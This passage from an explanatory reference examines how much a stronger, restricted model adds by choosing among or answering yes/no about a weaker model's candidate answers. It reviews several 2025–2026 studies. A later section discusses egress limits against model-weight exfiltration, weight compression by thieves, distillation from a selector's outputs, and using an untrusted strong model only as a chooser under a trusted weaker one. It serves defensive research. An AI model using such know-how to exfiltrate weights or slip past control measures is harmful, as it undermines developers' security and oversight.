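Selection should help most with facts that the weaker model gets right on some tries but not most. With eight independent candidates, a perfect selector adds the most when the weaker model is right about 26% of the time, raising accuracy on such questions to 91%. If the weaker model is right 1% of the time, the same selector adds less than 7 points, and if it is right 90% of the time, the selector can add at most 10 points.

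Facts from rarely read pages, questions asked backwards and events with moderate press coverage are the most likely to fall in this middle range. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as not recalled if the model was right on half or fewer of its tries at any one of the four questions, so some of the facts they counted this way would appear among eight candidate answers. Others would not, because a model can store a fact and still almost never write it.

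The size of the weaker model also matters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts and the largest 23%. A very small model asked for an obscure date will rarely include the correct one among its answers, so a good selector can help a mid-sized model more.

The selector must have learned the fact too, because judging answers by plausibility alone helps little. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering, those built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. A larger model from the same family is likely to have learned the fact, since Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rarely recalled a fact that the largest version missed.

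For encyclopaedic facts, many public models also meet that condition. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had already stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, so a restricted selector should add little there beyond what public models can do. It is most likely to have an advantage on specialised facts that the weaker model has partly learned and public models have not learned.

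## How much do answers to expert questions improve, and must the selector be the restricted model?

Answers to expert questions usually include reasoning, which gives a selector more information than four dates alone would. The selector can check the reasoning for mistakes as well as compare the conclusion with its own knowledge. A restricted model should be good at both, but many public models should be too.

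### One judge and fifteen writers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the gain depends on the model that writes the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each wrote 64 answers to every question, with their reasoning, and GPT-4o marked each answer correct or incorrect. The score is the share of accepted answers that were correct, which is the average score a person would get by picking one of the accepted answers at random.

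The expert questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with about ten options per question. One comparison used 154 of these questions, which the 15 models answered correctly 70–80% of the time on average. GPT-4o's verdicts helped weak-to-medium writers most and the strongest writers least. The same pattern appeared in mathematics and in reasoning about short texts.

On the full sets of questions, GPT-4o's checking closed 30–50% of the gap between most pairs of weaker and stronger writers. This measure differs from the gap recovered, as defined earlier, because GPT-4o checks both writers' answers. If checking lifts a weaker writer from 50% to 66% and a stronger one from 60% to 72%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so checking has closed 40% of it even though the weaker writer gained 16 points. Checking closed far more of the gap between two versions of Google's Gemma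 2 in mathematics, where the 9-billion-parameter model trailed the 27-billion-parameter one by 10.3 points before checking and 2.5 points after.

Zhou and colleagues also report one case that fits this reference's definition. On 181 mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% and GPT-4o scored 95.2% when each worked alone. When GPT-4o checked Qwen3-4B's answers, the score was 95.4%. Selection recovered the whole gap between the two models, which was only 1.4 points.

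A short calculation explains why the gain peaks in the middle. Suppose a writer is right with probability p on a question, and the judge accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Then:

share correct after checking = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The table combines these two rates with invented success rates and assumes that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers.

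| Writer's success rate | Wrong answers the judge rejects | Correct after checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 13% | 8 points |
| 50% | 68% | 74% | 24 points |
| 80% | 17% | 81% | 1 point |
| 80% | 68% | 92% | 12 points |

A very weak writer produces too few correct answers for the judge to find. A strong writer leaves less room for improvement, but the last two rows show that the larger problem is that its mistakes are harder to spot. If they were as easy to spot as the weaker model's, the strong writer would still gain 12 points.

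Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving an answer. Stronger models tend to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the judge gets a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion. On purely factual questions, an answer that is just a date has no reasoning to inspect, so a weak model's mistakes may be no easier to catch than a stronger model's.

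The judge often also solves the problem itself and rejects answers that differ from its own. In one probability problem, a small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o arrived at 1/5 and marked 1/3 as wrong. On hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

All of these models are old as of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current public models would beat it at both writing and judging answers. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a restricted model today, but the reasons for the peak still apply.

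### Small judges on mathematics and code

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how well a judge tells a correct answer from a wrong one when it sees both. They define the judge's edge as its accuracy minus 0.5, counting a tie as half right, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 0.5. The edge was 0.40 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 0.38 on GSM-Plus, which covers school math. It was 0.18 on programming contests and 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software.

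The judge recovered more of the available gain where its edge was larger. It recovered 85% of the gain a perfect selector would have made on MATH, 77% on GSM-Plus, 46% on the programming contests and 24% on the software repairs where its edge was 0.04.

A different model did much better on the same repair tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of them with one attempt. When it compared eight of its own repairs and chose one, it solved 76.4%. At least one of the eight worked in 79.0% of tasks, so the model recovered 78% of the possible gain without help from a stronger model.

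| Task | One answer | Simple rule | AI judge | Perfect selector | Room for a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 3.8 points |
| GSM-Plus | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 8.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 2.6 points |
| Programming contests | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 5.8 points |

The simple rule in mathematics is a majority vote. For software repairs, the rule is to choose the repair most similar to the others, and for programming contests, it is to run the example tests that come with each problem. Majority voting is a weak baseline in mathematics, where a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters beat it by 9 to 13 points.

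The last column gives the most that any restricted model could add by choosing among these candidates. It is small because public judges had already selected most of the correct answers. On SWE-bench, 89% of the unsolved tasks had no working repair among the eight attempts, and doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

The score also depended on how the judge compared candidates. When it marked each GSM-Plus answer separately, it gave its top mark to more than one answer in 93% of questions with eight candidates, and the score reached only 62.8%. Comparing the answers in pairs raised the score to 75.5%. Someone who tested a public selector by marking answers separately would underestimate what it can do and so overestimate the value of a restricted one.

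Selection sometimes added nothing, or did harm:

- In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program that checks whether a plan works raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. AI judges reached the same score at far greater cost.
- Among software repairs written by Gemma-4-31B, the AI judge's choices solved 61.0% of tasks. Picking the repair most like the others solved 62.6%.
- In CommonGen, where a model has to write a text containing certain words, the judge lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%, because what it preferred was not what the test rewarded.

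### Why code is a generous comparison

In the programming contests, running the example tests supplied with each problem worked as well as using the AI judge. A restricted judge would therefore have had to beat a check that requires no knowledge, but no such check exists for factual answers.

The judges in the SWE-bench experiment read the repairs without running them, so the comparison is less generous than it first appears. Even so, a judge can see how a repair is meant to work, follow the faulty step in the original program, and check whether the new code changes it.

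Extra information helped a judge choose among the same candidates. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the judge see the rest of the software as well as the repairs by Qwen3.6-27B, its advantage rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of the possible gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

Two of their smaller tests are more like factual questions, because the answers are short and can't be checked by running them. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more likely. AI judges raised accuracy by 1.0 point on SocialIQA and 0.1 on AlphaNLI, while a majority vote raised it by 0.6 and 0.8. The writer was already right more than 80% of the time on both tests, so there was less room to improve, but the results give no reason to expect the large improvements seen in mathematics.

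### When the form of an answer decides the choice

A selector can miss a correct answer because of how it is written. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer multiple-choice questions and kept up to eight candidates for each. Many candidates broke off mid-reasoning or ended with a number where the question asked for a letter. The researchers completed the unfinished answers, put the final answers into the expected form, and removed duplicates and stray text. A second copy of Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge school mathematics, chose among the candidates before and after this repair.

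The repair raised the score on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question core of the GPQA science set, from 5.6% to 19.2%, but slightly lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, from 23.6% to 22.8%.

The GPQA result is weaker than it looks. Even after the repair, the model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Besides changing the form of the answers, the repair generated four more completions per question, and coverage rose from 19% to 45%. If selection accuracy had stayed at its original 29%, the rise in coverage alone would have brought the score to about 13%, accounting for more than half of the improvement.

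Coverage also rose on MMLU-Pro, from 41% to 48%, but selection accuracy fell from 58% to 48%, which cancelled the benefit. The repair produced a correct candidate for 1,620 questions that had none before, but a majority vote over the same candidates got only 261 of them right. The vote also became less accurate on questions that had a correct candidate both before and after the repair.

In a cleaner test, Ma and colleagues changed only the words that introduced the final letter, from "Final answer" to "Option". This changed the judge's choice on about 10% of the MMLU-Pro questions they could test. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points, because the judge switched from a wrong answer to the right one about as often as it did the reverse.

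The marking program can distort the score more than the judge can. The same set of MMLU-Pro candidates scored 1.0% when the program looked for a number and 23.6% when it looked for a letter. A comparison of a restricted selector with a public one could show a difference this large by accident if the two return their choices in different forms.

Multiple-choice tests also inflate coverage. Eight random letters include the right one 90% of the time when there are four options, and 57% of the time when there are ten. When Ma and colleagues forced the model to finish every answer with a letter, GPQA coverage rose to 75%, but the score reached only 30%. Guesses are rarely right on open-ended questions, so coverage will usually be lower and each correct candidate will more often reflect something the weaker model has learned.

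### Does a stronger selector choose better?

Ma and colleagues gave the same GPQA candidates to several selectors, which allows a direct comparison.

| Selector | Original candidates | Repaired candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.7 billion parameters | 5.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge with 32 billion parameters | 6.6% | 23.2% |
| Majority vote | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| 8-billion model scoring the options | 17.7% | 28.3% |
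| Perfect selector | 19.2% | 45.5% |

On the original candidates, a majority vote beat the larger judge by 10 points, probably because a vote counts only readable letters, while a judge can pick a fluent text that never gives one. With a majority vote as the selector, the repair added 3 points instead of nearly 14.

On the repaired candidates, the larger judge beat the smaller one by 4.5 points. An 8-billion-parameter model did better than both by giving each option a probability instead of comparing whole answers. It led the larger judge by only ten questions out of 198, which could be chance, but it also led by 7 points on a set of 512 MMLU-Pro questions. Scoring the options is close to answering the question outright, which is a different ability from choosing among answers.

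Training can help a small judge match a larger one. Ma and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on 278 other GPQA questions, after which it averaged 24.9% on the repaired candidates, about the same as the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge. All of these scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so they are better evidence about how to set up a selector than about expert knowledge.

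Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer. GPT-4o improved results more overall, especially on questions of medium difficulty answered by a weak model. Its advantage shrank when the questions were very easy or very hard, or when the answering model was strong. In those cases neither judge helped much, usually adding 10 points or less.

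On hard knowledge questions, the better models were no better at judging answers. Zhou and colleagues defined hard questions as those the 15 models got right only 10–30% of the time, so even the best judge often didn't know the answer. A judge may need to know a lot about a subject before further ability improves its judgments. A restricted model in 2026 could know enough on questions where none of these 15 models did, but this experiment could not test that.

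### Votes and self-selection on open-ended questions

Majority voting works only when a program can match the answers. This is easy with letters and fairly easy with dates, but eight explanations of why a bridge failed will all use different words, so a model would first have to group them by meaning. So on open-ended expert questions, majority voting, the simplest alternative to a restricted selector, is often unavailable or works only as a rough measure of similarity. In the SWE-bench experiment, choosing by such a measure added 3 points to GPT-5.4 nano's single-attempt score, while having the model judge its own repairs added more than 9.

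Self-selection has no such limit, because a model can compare two explanations as easily as two dates. Its weakness is that the model judges its own mistakes. Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing by filtering their own answers to trivia questions. GPT-5.4 nano did far better at choosing among its own answers to software tasks, where rereading the code can reveal a fault. The results for expert questions probably lie between these two, depending on how much the answer relies on reasoning rather than memory.

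A person can also ask a different public model to judge, which avoids some of the shared mistakes.

### Many weak judges together

Anyone can use dozens of public judges, so they don't have to rely on a single one that may be unreliable. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) gathered 33 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters that can score answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the candidate answers.

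Averaging the judges' scores worked poorly because their success rates in picking answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting the better judges more heavily improved on a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but finding those weights took many questions with known answers. With only 1% of the answers known, the usual ways of setting weights lost most of the benefit.

Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. It turns every score into "accept" or "reject" and drops the least informative judges. It needs known answers for only about 1% of questions, which it uses to estimate what share of the candidate answers is correct.

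An example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and three judges make independent mistakes, with each judge equally likely to misjudge a correct answer and a wrong one. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for judges with accuracies x and y:

agreement = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

If judges A and B agree on 74% of candidates, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, and all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. A plain majority of the three would be right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than A alone. With weights based on their accuracies, A's vote counts for more than B's and C's combined.

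Across reasoning and mathematics test sets including GPQA Diamond, Weaver improved on Llama 3.3 70B's first answer by an average of 14.5%. It beat a majority vote by 13.5% and a plain average of the judges' scores by 17.1%. Its average score was 87.7%, close to that of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, answering alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give two figures for o3-mini, 86.7% and 88.2%. Weaver thus matched a model that was much more expensive to train, using only public judges with at most 72 billion parameters each.

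The computing power needed to run 33 judges is not much of an obstacle either. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing power for judging.

Weaver depends on judges making different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. If two judges have learned the same misconception, they agree more often, which raises the method's estimates of their accuracy. The danger is greatest on specialised questions, where it may be that none of the 33 judges has learned the deciding fact. Their agreement then reflects what sounds plausible, and no set of weights can supply the missing fact. Average results on well-known test sets may hide this problem, because public models have learned a lot about the subjects those sets cover.

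### Better candidates or a better chooser

Someone who lacks a better selector can look for better candidates instead. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied both approaches with a version of Twenty Questions. One model reads the problem that a recent machine-learning paper set out to solve and tries to work out the paper's main idea by asking up to 100 yes/no questions. A second model, which has the full paper, answers them. Every ten questions, the first model writes its best guess, and three AI judges score it from 1 to 10.

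In one version of the game, four models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) each proposed the next question, and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the average score over 200 papers was between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose. GPT-5.4 had been well ahead when the models played alone, and the weaker models gained more than a point from sharing proposals.

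The weaker models did not just copy the strongest one. GPT-OSS-120B chose GPT-5.4's question in 34% of rounds and its own in 30%. The weaker models also recognised good ideas they had failed to produce. When Gao and colleagues gave the models a list of possible research directions that included the paper's idea, many that had never reached the idea without the list converged on it within a few questions, and the weakest models benefited most.

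However, the game is only loosely related to choosing a factual answer. A question can be useful even when the guess behind it is wrong, and a model that has the paper answers it, so a poor choice is soon corrected. A selector that picks an answer with the wrong year gets no such correction. Judging whether a question is informative also depends more on general good sense than on knowing a particular fact. The result is therefore better evidence that good candidates matter than that all selectors are equally good.

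Ma and colleagues found something similar on MMLU-Pro when they used Qwen3-8B to write candidates and kept the same small judge. Coverage rose from 41% to 49% and the score from 23.6% to 26.6%. Selection accuracy fell from 58% to 54%, which fits the finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

A fair test of a restricted selector should use the best public model as the writer, because a person with free access to public models has no reason to use a weak one. With the best public writer, coverage is higher and a single answer is already good, but the remaining mistakes are subtle and the advantage of a stronger judge may be smaller. An experiment that pairs a restricted selector with a very small writer could show a large uplift that would not occur in practice.

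### Where a restricted selector should keep an edge

A simple formula shows how much a restricted selector gains from knowing specialised facts that public models lack. Suppose a selector picks correctly whenever it knows the fact that decides between the candidates. When it doesn't, it falls back on something like a majority vote, which finds a correct candidate in a share g of the questions that have one. If the restricted selector knows the deciding fact in a share R of those questions and the best public selector in a share P, then:

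marginal uplift = coverage × (R − P) × (1 − g)

The numbers in this table are invented, with g at 40% throughout.

| Kind of question | Coverage | Public selector knows | Restricted selector knows | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely published facts | 60% | 90% | 95% | 1.8 points |
| Specialised, few plausible answers | 60% | 10% | 70% | 21.6 points |
| Specialised, many possible answers | 5% | 10% | 70% | 1.8 points |

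On widely published facts, the public selector has nearly all the knowledge the restricted one has. In the last row, the restricted selector has far more knowledge but can rarely use it, because the weaker model almost never generates the correct answer. The weaker model is also public, so it tends to lack the same facts as the public selector.

The middle row requires a question whose answer the weaker model can guess but doesn't know. Suppose a village church's old bell came from one of five foundries, and only an unpublished order book records which. Public models know the five names. If the weaker model is equally likely to name any of them, a single answer is right 20% of the time, and a set of eight answers includes the right foundry 83% of the time. A public selector can only guess among them, so it stays at about 20%. A restricted model trained on the order book would reach 83%, and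 the whole 63-point gain would be marginal uplift.

If the question were how many kilograms the bell weighs, the same order book would be almost useless to a selector, because the weaker model's eight guesses would very rarely include the exact figure.

Greater skill can help a restricted model choose between answers, just as an extra fact can. The model might detect a flaw in an explanation that every public judge rates highly, which would give it an advantage on long expert answers where no single fact determines which is best. The advantage would be largest when the weaker model sometimes produces a correct explanation but cannot identify which of its explanations are correct.

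When a developer blocks a whole subject in its public model, the best public selector on that subject may be much weaker than that model is on other subjects. The restricted model must then be compared with models that can still be used to judge answers on the blocked subject, including open ones. It could have a real advantage as a selector on that subject even if its knowledge is typical of leading models, until another developer releases a model with equal knowledge that can be used to judge those answers.

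The restricted model also has an advantage as selector only if a public selector can't look up the knowledge needed to choose the right answer. Seeing the surrounding software helped the judge of Qwen3.6-27B's repairs, although the judge itself was no more capable, and a reference work could similarly help a selector with a factual question. If the foundry's order book were online, a public model that can search the web could choose the right name as reliably as a restricted model that had memorised the book.

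## How much can a strong model convey in a few bits?

A letter that picks one of eight answers carries at most three bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-bit channel, in which a small model writes ten yes/no questions and a stronger model answers each with one bit. They were studying how far text can be compressed, and neither model was restricted. The experiment still measures something close to selection, because the strong model conveys information without writing any text.

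### Ten questions and ten replies

The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the strong one Claude Opus 4.5, both from Anthropic. In the main version of the test:

1. Haiku answers the problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, all at once.
3. Opus replies yes or no to each.
4. Haiku revises its answer using the ten replies.

One programming task is to find the maximum difference between "available pairs" in a list of tuples, which are short groups of numbers. Haiku's original program compared numbers across the whole list. Haiku's first question to Opus was whether to do this. Opus answered no, and Haiku's revised program compared numbers only within each tuple.

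Ten bits is very little information compared with a full answer. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts, Opus's full answers averaged 711 tokens, or nearly 12,000 bits if every token is given equal weight. Ten yes-or-no replies carry less than ten bits if they are predictable. If Haiku can expect a yes 80% of the time, the ten replies convey about 7.2 bits on average.

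Rinberg and colleagues report that this exchange recovered 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. The gap is the set of questions that Haiku first got wrong and Opus got right. The 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems.

This measure counts the answers that improved but ignores those that got worse, unlike the gap recovered as defined earlier. In competition geometry, the exchange fixed about 19 of the 51 problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. In a separate test with a slightly different version of the exchange, Haiku ended up wrong on 11% of the geometry problems that it, Opus and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet had all solved at first. There were 289 such problems, so at that rate Haiku would lose about 33 correct answers. Haiku had no such losses in school mathematics in the same test.

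### When Haiku answers its own questions

Writing ten questions about a solution makes a model look at it again, which could help even if the replies were worthless, so Rinberg and colleagues ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. The table gives the share of problems recovered, averaged over three runs, again among those that Haiku first got wrong and Opus got right.

| Test | Questions | Haiku replies (control) | Opus replies | Opus replies and writes the questions |
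|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Much of the headline recovery comes from Haiku correcting itself. Haiku's own replies achieved about four fifths as much as Opus's replies on GSM8K and HLE, and nearly as much on MBPP.

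HLE is the closest of these tests to open-ended expert questions, although some of its questions are multiple-choice. On the full set of 2,158 questions, Haiku scored 4.7% and Opus 12.2%. Haiku recovered about 16 of the 206 questions in the table when Opus replied and about 13 when it replied to itself, a difference of about three correct answers across the full set.

The advantage on HLE is small, but it also appeared with other models. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, as the small model, scored 7.4% on a set of difficult HLE questions with Opus replying and 5.2% without. With an older pair of Claude models, the scores were 5.5% and 2.4%.

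The GPQA result is weak evidence because it covers only 15 problems and varied widely between runs. It does show that Haiku used the channel poorly. Each GPQA problem has four options, so Haiku could have found Opus's answer with two yes-or-no questions, "Is it A or B?" and "Is it A or C?" Haiku had ten questions and still recovered only 40% of these problems.

A published example from GSM8K shows how self-correction can look like help. A shopper buys food and household goods and pays 10% tax on the household goods only. Haiku's first total was wrong. Its ninth question was whether the correct total was $16, and Opus replied no, although $16 is correct. Rinberg and colleagues present this exchange as Opus catching an arithmetic error. Haiku seems to have found the right total while writing its questions, and it gave that total as its final answer despite Opus's wrong reply.

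A companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, breaks down the successful cases. In 31% of them, Opus replied yes to every question, so it never pointed to a mistake. In another 37%, most replies were yes but one or two exposed a misconception. In one of these, Haiku had misread the phrase "10 times more than the fourth friend", and Opus's reply to a question about it showed that the reading was wrong.

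### Did Opus have the answer key?

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the replying model could see the correct answer. The main text says it had the answer for reference, but an appendix says the main results came from runs in which it used its own solution, and that only a separate test supplied the correct answer. The wrong reply about the $16 total is easier to explain if Opus didn't have the correct answer.

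If Opus did have the key, the results are better evidence of how well yes/no replies can pass on a known answer than of the value of Opus's own knowledge. The key may have made little difference on the questions in the table, because Opus had already answered them correctly once. But one correct answer on HLE is weak evidence of knowledge. When Haiku retried 30 HLE questions that all three Claude models had answered correctly, it got 25 wrong.

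The key would matter more in the control, where Haiku replied to itself, because Haiku had failed all of these questions. If Haiku had the key there, some of its apparent self-correction came from the key, and the table understates what Opus added. If only Opus had the key, the table overstates what Opus added.

Rinberg and colleagues also ran a version in which the replying model definitely worked from its own solution. Haiku asked its questions in two batches of five, and an AI judge could end the exchange after the first. The average score across all eight test sets was 22.0% when Opus replied and 21.9% when Haiku did. On HLE, Opus's replies did worse than Haiku's own by about two questions out of 150. In the test with the answer key and no judge, the averages were 26.6% with Opus and 23.9% with Haiku.

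These averages cover every question that at least one of the three Claude models got wrong, including some that Haiku initially answered correctly, so they are useful for comparing conditions but are not pure recovery rates.

It isn't clear whether the missing key or the judge caused the drop. The judge ended 90% of GPQA exchanges early, but a stricter judge that allowed more questions did not improve the results. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the missing key. But if the appendix describes the main runs correctly, they averaged 25.8% without a key, less than a point below the test that supplied one, which makes the judge the more likely cause. Under any of these interpretations, Opus's replies added less than three points on average to what Haiku achieved by questioning itself.

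### Better questions help more than extra bits

When Opus also wrote the questions, recovery on HLE rose to 13.1%, or about 27 of the 206 problems. But this version conveys more than ten bits, because a question can contain a hint. For example, "Should you compare only numbers in the same tuple?" gives a programmer the right idea before anyone answers it. Rinberg and colleagues included this version to simulate a small model that asks better questions, and it shows how much room there is for improvement.

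Asking more questions hardly helped. When Opus answered 100 questions instead of ten, recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K but fell from 37.9% to 35.6% on MBPP and from 7.9% to 7.6% on HLE.

The companion post describes two common ways the questions fail. Sometimes Haiku checks every step of a solution whose starting point is wrong. In one algebra problem, Opus confirmed all the steps, but Haiku never asked about the faulty set-up. At other times Haiku is too confused to ask anything useful. On programming tasks, it asked whether to handle unusual inputs or add labels to the code when the bug was somewhere else.

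In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) found similar weaknesses when the adviser could reply in full sentences. They let small models consult a stronger one once while solving mathematics and programming problems. The small models did not reliably ask for help more often on harder problems, and many of their questions left out information the adviser needed. When they did ask, consulting the adviser often lowered their accuracy.

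Training made a large difference. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to decide when to ask and a second copy to write the questions. For the same spending on the adviser, the pair was more accurate than existing ways of sharing work between two models. The ten-bit results come from a small model that wasn't trained to ask questions, so a trained one could probably learn more from the same ten replies.

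### Choosing instead of replying

Rinberg and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the large model choose among N candidates from the small one, which takes log₂ N bits. They report in a footnote that they explored this and that it "meaningfully lengthened responses", which cancelled the gains from compression. They consider this an engineering problem. They give no accuracy figures, so the footnote is not evidence that choosing fails to improve answers.

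Their appendices do include a different kind of selection. Haiku wrote ten solutions in a single reply to each of 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A solution picked at random was right 30% of the time, and the one that compressed best, meaning the one whose text a language model could predict most easily, was right 38% of the time. The difference is only about seven problems, and it disappeared when Haiku shortened its solutions before the selection. Still, a rule that ignores whether the mathematics is correct may have gained 8 percentage points, which is a reason to try simple rules before attributing a gain to the selector's capability.

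No published test of the scheme appears to have followed. In the comments on *text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a copy of the companion post on the forum LessWrong, a reader describes trying something similar in order to use a strong model that might be untrustworthy. A trusted weaker model proposed several actions, and the strong model only chose among them. The reader gives no results but suspects that yes/no questions work better, because the amount of text needed grows much faster when the strong model chooses among candidates. Conveying ten bits takes ten yes/no questions or one choice among 1,024 candidates.

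The first few bits require only a few candidates, however, and they can raise accuracy a lot. On GSM-Plus, the AI judge that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested raised accuracy from 49.1% to 60.2% by choosing between two candidates, to 69.7% with four and to 75.5% with eight. The first bit added about 11 points, the second 9.5 and the third 6. These gains can't be compared directly with Haiku's, since Haiku already scored 90% on the similar GSM8K test.

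The two channels also correct different mistakes. A reply can expose a misconception that affects everything the weaker model writes. In the tuple task, a single "no" from Opus was enough to fix Haiku's mistake of comparing numbers across the whole list. If Opus had instead been choosing among eight programs that all made this mistake, it could only have endorsed a wrong one.

By asking yes/no questions, the weaker model can also get answers it would almost never write itself, such as the exact weight of the church bell. If the bell weighs less than 4,096 kilograms, twelve questions that each halve the range will find its weight to the nearest kilogram. In principle, 17 such questions are enough to find the first five decimal places of √17, although Rinberg and colleagues claim that no sequence of yes/no questions would help a small model that can't work them out. Haiku used its questions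 to check a solution it already had, and checking a solution can't find a number by halving the range.

When a selector chooses among whole answers, the weaker model doesn't have to find its own error. In the algebra problem with the faulty set-up, Haiku never asked the relevant question. A selector reading several complete solutions could have rejected that one, provided that another candidate started correctly. Selection also leaves the chosen answer unchanged, whereas after ten replies Haiku still has to make the correction itself and can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

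A much wider channel doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested 48 pairs of open models, with one model reading the other's full answer and then writing its own final answer. When the stronger model was the reviewer, the final answers were better than that model's answers working alone in only one pair. Reviewers tended to follow the answer they had read. When the stronger model could solve a question alone and the weaker one got it wrong, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time.

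Picking one of the two models' separate answers was 4.2 points more accurate on average than review by the stronger model. That choice takes only one bit, but one of the two options was the stronger model's own answer. A selector choosing among a weaker model's candidates doesn't have that option.

### A limit on outgoing data

Rinberg and colleagues were interested in compression because it could help protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed limiting how much data can leave the data centre. If the limit is 100 gigabytes a day, even an intruder who controls every computer inside needs ten days to copy out a 1,000-gigabyte model.

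*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting models, calls for hardware to enforce them, so that they hold even if nobody notices a theft.

The limit can't be lower than the amount of text that customers need to receive. The companion post estimates very roughly that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit that allows normal traffic would delay a thief by only one day. Compressing the text allows a tighter limit:

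| How the text leaves | Time to steal a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day |
| Chat text, compressed with a specialised language model | 10 days |
| Mathematics and code answers, shortened and then compressed | 20 days |
| Ten yes/no replies per answer, if this always worked | 250 days |

The last row is hypothetical because the ten replies usually don't include the right answer. A thief can also compress the weights, which shortens all of these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies such compression and still recommends upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences.

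These limits work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states this as an assumption and requires other controls where it doesn't hold. A selector's answers are so small that the limits don't restrain it. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day with ten yes/no replies each. It sends out 1.25 megabytes a day, so sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would take more than 2,000 years. Choosing among eight candidates for each question would take less than a third as much data. Each question could still get a correction or a better answer.

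The questions and candidates don't count towards the limit, because they travel into the data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, and a selector's replies would satisfy that rule too.

The volume of data is a good measure of the risk of theft, because a stolen model is of little use until most of it has been copied out. But it doesn't reliably show how much a single reply helps someone, which depends on what that person already has. The companion post makes the same distinction, stressing that its compression schemes are "not a safety mechanism" against dangerous requests.

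Small outputs can also add up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone might recreate a model by training another on its outputs, without access to its weights. This would be much slower with a selector, because its letters reveal far less per question than full answers do. But someone who saved the chosen answers to thousands of questions could train the weaker model on them and keep some of the improvement after losing access to the selector.

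## How can choosing be told apart from solving, and uplift measured fairly?

A model that replies "B" to the ferry question may have compared the four dates, or it may have recalled 1894 before reading them and then looked for it in the list. The reply is the same either way, so we can't tell from a selector's score how much of it comes from choosing and how much from already being able to answer the question.

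### How multiple choice hides the difference

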